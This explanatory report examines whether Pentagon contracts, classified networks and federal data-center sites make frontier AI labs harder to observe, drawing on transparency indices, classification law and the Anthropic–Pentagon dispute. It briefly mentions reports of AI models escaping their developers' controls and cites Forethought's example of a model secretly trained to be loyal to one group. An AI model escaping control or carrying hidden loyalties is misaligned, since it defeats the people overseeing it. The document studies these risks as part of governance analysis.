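# Whether defense contracts and government sites make private AI labs harder to observe

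## What outsiders can see of an AI lab, and how classification works

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best-known American examples. Since 2025 these companies have signed contracts with the US Department of Defense, several have put models on government networks that hold secret information, and the Department of Energy has offered federal land for private AI data centers. States have long run secret programs on weapons, satellites and codebreaking that outsiders could barely observe. Whether a company that works for such a state becomes equally hard to observe depends on how much outsiders could see before, and on how US secrecy rules affect the people, documents and machines they cover.

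Observability means how well someone outside a project can tell what it has built, what it is building and how fast. It depends on the observer. The public and independent researchers rely on what companies publish and what leaks. Rival companies read the same material, but they also hire each other's staff and buy from the same chip makers. Rival states can also use espionage and their own satellites. The US government can buy access, ask for confidential briefings or require disclosure by law. The fifth observer is the developer itself, which normally knows its own product but may have no idea what a customer does with a model on a sealed network.

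A model's use, abilities, training and hardware can each be secret while the others are open. For example, an army can hide what it asks a chatbot to do while millions of people use the same chatbot.

### The channels into a private lab

Outsiders learn most from models they can try for themselves. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines a set of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Outsiders learn less when a company restricts access to a model. At about the same time, OpenAI was limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Everyone else had to rely on reported results, such as the 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws that the model found in the Firefox browser.

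Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These usually come out with the model, though some results appear earlier. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark scores and described a large jump in the model's hacking ability (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

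Outsiders can learn about a lab's methods, and occasionally its pace, from its papers and technical posts. In December 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model is one that has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Outsiders could use these figures to follow raw progress without seeing any unreleased product, as long as OpenAI keeps publishing them and measures perplexity the same way.

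Outsiders learn about AI labs from staff, some of whom resign so that they can speak. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and told WIRED that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". Outsiders can learn from such testimony what insiders expect, but it rarely includes figures that anyone could check.

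Company filings do include figures. When Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on October 26, 2026, it had to publish a prospectus (an S-1). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, at most 27 percent of it on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, which no test of a released product could have revealed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, so rivals and governments can learn something about the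 direction of the research as well as its cost.

Buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 96 AI data centers using satellite images and permits, and estimates their combined capacity for computing equipment at 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts, is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

The last channel is trouble that affects people outside the lab. By August 2026, enough was public about models escaping their developers' controls that *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) could report on the government's response. The government and the companies kept secret the safety measures under discussion.

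### How much is missing already

The most systematic measure of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported this edition as the current one.

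Part of the fall in the average score reflects a change in the test, because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and raised the bar for others. But some of the fall is real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

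Companies are fairly open about tests of their models' abilities and risks. They disclose least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

These scores have no obvious relationship to government work. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its tools into agencies that do classified work, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC report in Spanish. Anthropic ranked second in 2025 among the six companies the index has followed since 2023. Thirteen companies are too few to prove much, and the index grades what a company publishes about its flagship product, which leaves out military use.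 Still, classification rules can hardly explain xAI's score of 14, since those rules don't stop a company from publishing the size of a commercial chatbot.

The gap in training compute matters most for judging pace, because compute is one of the main inputs to a model's ability. No developer of a leading closed model released in 2026 appears to have published the figure. An outsider can try to bound it from the buildings. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2, the data center in Memphis that belongs to xAI's parent, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips of the same computing power. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in training. Suppose the entire site trained a single model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent of that peak:

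1.1 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If a quarter of the site ran the job in 30 days, the estimate drops to about 3 × 10²⁶, a twelfth as much. A satellite image can't show which of these happened, because the same halls can be used for experiments, training and serving customers.

Filings do not supply the missing information either. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the public version of the S-1 also omits the total of the company's computing commitments. Published estimates differ considerably. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade. *Anthropic plans to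 spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title, and MarketWatch estimated as much as $807 billion. The estimates count different things, and a reader cannot reconcile them from the public filing.

Least visible of all is what a lab does with its models in-house. Internal deployment usually means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Charnock and colleagues define it by the job instead. For them it covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. They ask developers to report on the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of these models every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. Four questions come first on their list:

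- which worrying behaviors the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

Companies have reasons not to disclose everything. Reporting a shift of compute toward internal work could reveal to competitors that a new training run has begun, or push them to speed up their own, and a detailed account of safeguards would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing a summary and giving the details only to regulators and trusted auditors. They concede that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify. They argue that companies would have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later hold the written record against them, but this assumes that someone can eventually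 check whether the reports were accurate.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, as Charnock and colleagues mention in their discussion of limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers nonpublic versions of their misuse filters. So the US government already sees more of these labs than the public does, through ordinary confidential agreements and without classifying anything.

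Outsiders can see far less of some private labs. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 research start-ups founded over two years that together raised $23 billion; fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion and describes itself as having one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. A lab with nothing on sale lacks the most informative channel for outside observation, so it can be hard to observe even without a defense contract.

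### How classification works

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, allows designated officials to classify information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it, if disclosure could harm national security. The order sets three levels: information is Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". A company's own research normally falls outside the order, since the government neither owns nor controls it. It is harder to tell whether the order applies when the government pays for the research or supplies the data. A separate, stricter law covers nuclear weapons information.

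To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission with a legal duty of secrecy attached. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign ties and conduct, and the applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement that outlasts the job. A company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it on the ground that a contract requires access. Before granting the clearance, officials clear the company's key managers and examine its ownership, particularly whether foreigners could influence the company. The company doesn't have to clear its whole workforce, so a lab may have a few dozen cleared engineers and several thousand colleagues who are not allowed to ask about their classified work.

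To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that a specific task requires that information. A chief executive with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read what the company's cleared engineers are handling.

The government protects its most sensitive work with special access programs, which admit people by name and impose controls beyond those normal for the classification level. Officials acknowledge some of these programs and decline to confirm that others exist. The Secretary of Defense can restrict notice of a small number of them to the chairs and senior minority members of the congressional defense committees. Intelligence agencies have a parallel system of compartments, and people may handle that material only in an accredited room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

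Computers are restricted in the same way. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the supplier's own systems. Technicians bring software in through a controlled transfer, and very little comes back out. On its ordinary cloud service, an AI developer can log requests, search them for misuse and replace the model overnight, but on an air-gapped network it can do these things only if the contract gives its cleared staff access. The public loses less than the developer does, at least in what it can learn about the model's abilities. If the military runs the same model that everyone else can buy, public tests still measure those abilities fairly well.

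### Six steps of involvement

How much disappears from view therefore depends on what the company does for the government. Six steps cover the range.

1. Unclassified sales. The government buys a commercial service for everyday work. At the end of August 2026 the Defense Department added ChatGPT and Grok to its general AI portal, GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.

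2. An existing model on a classified network. This is classified deployment in its simplest form. On May 1, 2026 the department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, the owner of xAI; the list is in AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Anthropic was missing because of a dispute over limits on military use, as Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, explains, although its Claude had earlier been among the only language models with approval for these networks, according to Fortune (2026).

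3. A model variant made for classified use. Here the developer or the customer alters the model itself, so public tests of the commercial version no longer fully describe it. The military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request that came to light only through a lawsuit over public records, as Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported. A request does not prove that OpenAI delivered such a variant.

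4. Weights or training on a government machine. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Training goes further than running. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to combine copies of companies' models with classified data in accredited data centers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only rarely and with a clearance. A developer could then own a model whose later training it had never seen.

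5. Private data centers on government land. The Department of Energy's offer of federal sites belongs here. The company builds and runs the machines, and the government is the landlord.

6. Frontier research that is itself classified. The lab's work on its most capable general models, including its methods and results, becomes secret.

The order follows how deeply company and government are entangled, which is not quite the same as how much they hide. For example, a data center on federal land (step 5) might train only commercial models, and outsiders could then see more of it than of a specially altered model on a secret network (step 3). Real projects also fall between steps. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense customers (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos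 are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). This puts private equipment under government secrecy rules, which is close to step 4, though the government need not own the machines. A government-hosted lab is a company-run developer that does its research or training on premises or networks the government controls. Both training on a government machine and classified frontier research can produce one.

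Nobody appears to have reported publicly that a frontier lab has reached step 6. The Pentagon's training plan comes closest, but it takes a copy of a company's existing model and trains it further on military data, while the company keeps the research behind the original. The lack of reports is some evidence that no lab has reached this step, since journalists have followed the labs' military work closely enough to sue for the contracts. It is weaker evidence than it would be on most subjects, because officials may decline to confirm that a special access program exists. A lab could also run classified research alongside its commercial research and keep releasing models as before. Outsiders who tested those models would then be measuring only a lower bound on the lab's capabilities.

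## Three views on what government work does to a lab's visibility

People disagree about how much of a lab defense contracts and government sites would hide. On what might be called the opacity view, a lab that works for the military becomes about as hard to observe as the military's own programs. On the visibility view, the lab stays fairly easy to observe because it still needs enormous buildings and paying customers. People who hold the security view expect secrecy and accept it as necessary to keep the technology from foreign spies. They care mainly about whether American officials can observe the lab. These views overlap, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), a paper on AI institutions modeled on nuclear ones, contains arguments for all three.

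### The opacity view

On April 27, 2026, hundreds of Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a deal that would put the company's Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter that day, while Google and the Pentagon were still negotiating. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) counted more than 600 signers, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

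The signers wanted to keep Google's AI out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to The Next Web, they reasoned that Google could not monitor or limit what the military did with its tools on an air-gapped network. The company would therefore have to refuse all classified work to be sure of avoiding harmful uses. "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," the signers wrote. The News quoted an unnamed organizer as saying that "classified workloads are by definition opaque".

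The signers identified a real loss for the developer, which can watch for misuse on its own cloud service. No amount of public testing would make up for that loss.

Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan notes that Google could also point to the legal and business risks of refusing and to competitors that had accepted similar terms. Neither point answers the signers' claim that Google would not be able to see how the military used its models. The better reply is that this claim concerns only how the models are used, since anyone can still test the commercial version of Gemini.

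Secrecy might still spread from the classified work to the rest of the company. A Google DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity told Nolan that many colleagues were unaware of the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them. Laura Nolan, a former employee, resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage and that Google left after a staff revolt in 2018. Afterwards, she said, the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If employees know less about their own company, outsiders who rely on them also learn less. No classification rule required these choices by managers, so they are evidence for a milder version of the opacity view, in which military work gives a company reasons to keep quiet about things it could legally discuss.

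Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, doubts that even the government looks closely enough. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescale of the Pentagon's contracts with four developers of frontier models. She also said that the Department of Defense had recently cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half, and that military and safety-critical systems had always required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims.

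Khlaaf was talking about testing rather than secrecy, but testing matters more on a classified network. When neither the public nor the developer can observe a model in use, the department's own testers are among the few who can, and a smaller office will probably find fewer problems. Her interview also contains some evidence against the opacity view. She used public information and published test results to argue that the four models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards, which was possible because the military was buying models that outsiders could examine.

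The most serious argument for worrying about opacity comes from the Cold War. Belfield writes that secrecy and compartmentalization were "a key contributing factor" to several panics that encouraged arms racing, including the American "bomber gap" and "missile gap". In the mid-1950s American officials mistakenly feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States, and later in the decade they made the same mistake about missiles.

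Secrecy on both sides helped the errors persist. The Soviet Union hid its forces, so American analysts had to guess. President Dwight Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he could not publish them without exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States had already sped up its own missile programs. Belfield also mentions a Soviet case, the fear of falling behind in biological weapons.

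Something similar could happen with AI. If a rival state cannot tell how capable an American lab's models are, it may assume the worst and speed up its own work. American officials who see that response may then speed up too. Within the secret project, few people could question the estimates. Belfield thinks a national AI project could hide the start of a large training run more easily than a project shared with allies, since the allies would need to know when the run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use.

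The analogy has limits. Belfield is describing a heavily secured project, which is very different from a company that sells the army a chatbot. Photographs helped to end fears of a missile gap because analysts could count missiles. They can also count data centers and estimate the chips inside, but they cannot photograph a model's abilities, so an "AI gap" panic is most likely where a lab classifies its research and releases nothing. Belfield still favors a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies. To limit the damage from secrecy, he suggests a culture of internal debate, strong protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts.

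Rival labs are another check that people fear losing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if Western governments merged all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each competing lab employs experts who understand its rivals' technology and have a motive to expose malpractice. After a merger, there would be fewer such experts. Forethought's most worrying example is a model secretly trained to be loyal to a particular person or group, which would be more likely to go unnoticed with fewer independent experts.

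A merged project could publish its capabilities and risk analyses, or let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought replies that the project's leaders could drop these arrangements at any time, whereas competing companies must keep selling to survive.

This argument is about centralization rather than contracts. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 covered several competing companies and left them as separate as before. The argument would apply if government work led to a merger, or if secrecy rules stopped experts at one lab from examining another lab's models. Forethought calls its note rough and is very uncertain whether centralization would be good or bad overall.

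### The visibility view

Epoch AI holds that large data centers, unlike the Manhattan Project, are hard to hide, and Belfield's figures help explain why. He writes that frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". In 2024 he projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. That is nearly five times the capacity of the New Carlisle site, currently the largest by power that Epoch AI tracks.

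The chips are also hard to buy in secret. For many steps in the AI supply chain, only one to three companies can do the work. By comparison, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls because they could be used in weapons. A government that wanted to hide a very large AI project would have to conceal the buildings, the power supply and large orders placed with a handful of suppliers. Some of those suppliers, such as Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC, publish quarterly accounts.

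Belfield says that his case would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed, or developers could spread training across many sites. The larger problem is that the size of a site does not show what its chips are doing, as with Colossus 2. The infrastructure argument therefore gives strong support to the view that outsiders can observe a lab's machines, but weak support to the view that they can observe its models.

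People who expect labs to stay visible also point out that the state is usually just a customer for militarily useful technology. Bostrom observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman develop and make most advanced American defense equipment. Investors can usually buy their shares, and the government typically owns no stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), that Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology in its 707 airliner. He adds that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but is free to develop and sell civilian jets. A lab with a defense business might likewise keep its commercial work visible.

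But the US government is an unusual customer. Bostrom lists some of its powers over defense contractors:

- It decides who gets a security clearance.
- It restricts what technical information a contractor may share with foreigners.
- It places its own employees in contractors' plants to monitor production and quality.
- It can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and fill government orders first.
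- It can block foreign investments or attach conditions to them.

Compulsory disclosure and inspectors in the plant let the government see more, but the public learns nothing new. Clearances and export rules mostly keep information from outsiders.

Some of this power comes from the government being the main buyer of products such as fighter jets. A company that sold only stealth fighters could hardly survive losing the government's business, but frontier labs have many other buyers. Nolan reports that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court and still filed for a share sale that October.

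Those other buyers are also the best reason to expect labs to remain visible. Forethought argues that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Every release gives outsiders a model to test. A lab that stopped releasing models would lose customers to its competitors, so it has a reason to continue even without goodwill or a disclosure law. Investors also want information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a delayed training run in its prospectus.

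The commercial incentive is weaker if the government restricts what labs may sell. Bostrom thinks the US government might limit foreign sales of the most capable AI, and possibly sales to American citizens too, because a model that is useful in business could also be useful in war. Aschenbrenner expects military needs to dominate the first years of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), and civilian uses to flourish only after that dangerous period. Outsiders would then have no product to test when they most wanted to know what the technology could do.

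A company also doesn't have to sell its best model to compete with other released products. It can sell one that is good enough and may keep a stronger one for its own research, as labs did before they had classified contracts. Public sales therefore give outsiders only a minimum estimate of a lab's abilities, which may be months out of date.

### The security view

Some people think private labs are already visible to the wrong observers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, spent 12 months studying how a government-backed project to build superintelligence might work, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that the US government "lacks situational awareness" of what frontier models can do. They write that the Chinese Communist Party may, at any given time, have a better idea of OpenAI's latest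 advances than Washington does. American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, a restriction that Chinese agencies don't face. A former lab researcher also told them that labs were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

If this is right, a more secretive lab could be easier for the US government to observe and harder for China. Readers cannot fully check the account, because many interviewees are anonymous and the authors blacked out parts of the report. They have not publicly proved their boldest claim, that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. The US government has also learned more since April 2025, partly through confidential testing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

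Aschenbrenner goes further and predicts that by 2027 or 2028 there will be some form of government AGI project. He gives several reasons:

- Private companies probably cannot stop a determined Chinese effort to steal model weights.
- No chief executive should have sole command of a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.
- Competing labs may rush past warning signs, whereas a single project could spend some of its lead on safety.
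- The government would have to defend the country against hostile uses of AI and enforce limits on its spread.

Theft matters most in this argument, since Aschenbrenner says that security alone would in some sense justify the project. Anyone who steals the weights has a working copy of the model, which erases the American lead. Developers need that lead to be able to slow down when a safety test gives an ambiguous result, so on this reasoning secrecy makes caution possible.

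Aschenbrenner doesn't think researchers would have to become government employees. The labs could work with the government as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does with the Pentagon, perhaps through a joint venture that includes the cloud companies. But he expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location and work inside a SCIF, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. This would be close to the last of the six steps, which no lab is publicly known to have reached. He presents it as a forecast, saying the project is inevitable but may not be run well.

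*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) presents the same view in more practical terms, using a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. It estimates that labs could use private money to defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers (level 3) within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones (level 4) within two to three years. Level 5, which is meant to withstand states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and require government help, including counterintelligence support and air-gapped facilities at secure locations.

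Gekker and colleagues call the Department of Energy and its national laboratories "natural starting points" for such partnerships. These laboratories already protect nuclear materials and Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists. They also want security clearances, or similar vetting, for AI lab staff who handle model weights and other sensitive material. A lab that accepted all of these proposals would be a government-hosted lab even if it never worked on a weapon.

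These recommendations rest on expert judgment, gathered through interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI labs and governments, and the paper discloses that Irregular could benefit from some of its proposals. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this conflict in mind. The conflict is a reason for some caution about the paper's view of how much auditing labs need, but it doesn't undermine the basic claim that a company cannot run its own counterintelligence service.

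Supporters of the security view do want oversight of the project. Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He says this probably shouldn't happen again and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Harris and Harris want controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly through a joint board of government and industry. Such a board would be a weak outside check, because it would represent the two parties whose work needs auditing. Aschenbrenner also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on a government project would operate.

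Tighter security would also make labs harder for the public to observe. Belfield writes that at the two highest security levels, staff might have to be citizens, would face questions about their finances and drug use, would need permission to travel to foreign conferences, and would work in windowless rooms without personal devices. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. Researchers would also give fewer talks and have fewer casual conversations with people at other labs, which are some of the ways outsiders learn about a lab's work.

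How much the public can learn about a lab depends on what the government decides to protect. A thief wants the model weights and training methods. A lab could keep both on an isolated network and still publish test results, reports of serious incidents and the total compute it used. High security therefore doesn't necessarily hide what the lab's models can do. That information becomes secret if officials also classify the test results, or if managers decide that saying nothing is safer.

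Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI, investors around the world could buy shares, and the host government would set the rules. The current system resembles this in some ways. Bostrom argues that a company would operate in civil society, "where there is more transparency", rather than inside a project run by the security state. The company and the government would each have enough power to restrain the other. He also doubts that elected officials would be able to see into a state project by default, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and they received little information.

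Bostrom makes a numerical argument about ownership too. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. Suppose that they owned a national project in exactly equal shares and everyone else owned nothing. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything, would be:

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the figure for global stock ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. The difference is small, the second figure is only an estimate, and a citizen's vote is a different kind of influence from a share. A listed company has to send regular information to its investors, including those abroad, which matters more for observability than this comparison does.

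The model only partly addresses the security view. Bostrom would let the government vet technical staff, insist on measures against espionage, and have representatives inside the company. These measures would bring back some of the secrecy he hopes to avoid. He also does not guarantee much disclosure. He names disclosure rules as one reason AI companies have stayed private, and mentions that a company could minimize those requirements by listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda.

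Bostrom's model also conflicts with classified work because it would encourage foreign investors, including those from rival powers, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Officials examine foreign influence before they give a company a facility clearance, and they may cap foreign holdings or restrict what foreign investors can learn. A lab that wanted both foreign investors and classified work would probably have to put that work in a separate subsidiary, and the foreign shareholders would then know little about it.

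### The facts that divide them

The sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they mean different kinds of government work. The Google signers objected to running an existing model on a classified network. Gekker and colleagues are writing about secure computing sites, and Aschenbrenner expects the research itself to move into secure facilities. Someone could consistently think that running an existing model on a classified network hides little about a lab's abilities and that moving the research hides nearly everything.

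Classified work hides how the military uses a model. It may also hide what the model can do, depending largely on whether the developer changes the model for the customer. According to Nolan, Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said after the Google deal that the company had agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Such a change affects what a model refuses to do more than how capable it is, but outsiders could not test the result.

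The visibility view also depends on the machines staying in sight. A fence around federal land keeps people out but may do little to hide the size of the buildings or their power supply. If the government can hide those too, the situation would be much closer to the Manhattan Project.

Secrecy rules for government work might override some of the disclosure laws that let investors, regulators and people who request public records demand information from or about an ordinary company. If these exemptions are narrow, Bostrom's trust in civil society looks more justified.

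People may also stop talking, though so far some have spoken openly about Google's military work. Turner has left the company and published an account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in October that two researchers' departures had drawn fresh attention to the agreements. But objecting to a deal that the Pentagon has announced is much safer than describing what happens on a classified network, for which a cleared engineer could face prosecution.

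It is unclear whether outsiders can still check a lab's work when it is secret. The security view depends on this more than the other views do, because its supporters ask the public to accept less information in return for better oversight by officials. That exchange is more reasonable if independent inspectors can enter a secure site, test the models and publish conclusions that would not help a thief. If they cannot, outsiders will have to rely on what the people running the project tell them.

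## What the Pentagon's AI contracts hide and what has come out

The Pentagon disclosed little about its first contracts with frontier labs. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) wrote that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks largely by itself, for uses including warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The announcement did not list what the companies had to deliver or any limits on how the military could use the AI. Outsiders have since learned much more, mainly because a news organization sued for the contracts and Anthropic sued the government.

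### From the first awards to the break with Anthropic

The military was already using Anthropic's Claude when it made the awards. Defense and intelligence agencies had started using it in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models reserved for national security customers. The Pentagon had also vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That order is also the fullest public account of how the relationship ended.

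In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

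Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks that same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. xAI also agreed to classified use, and Google amended its contract in late April despite its employees' letter. The other four companies in the Pentagon's May 1 announcement signed more recently, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*.

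Anthropic has been fighting the government in two courts because Hegseth relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The California court suspended the government's measures on March 26, 2026 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In Washington, D.C., a three-judge appeals panel upheld the designation under FASCSA 2–1 on September 25. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain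 Risk* (2026).

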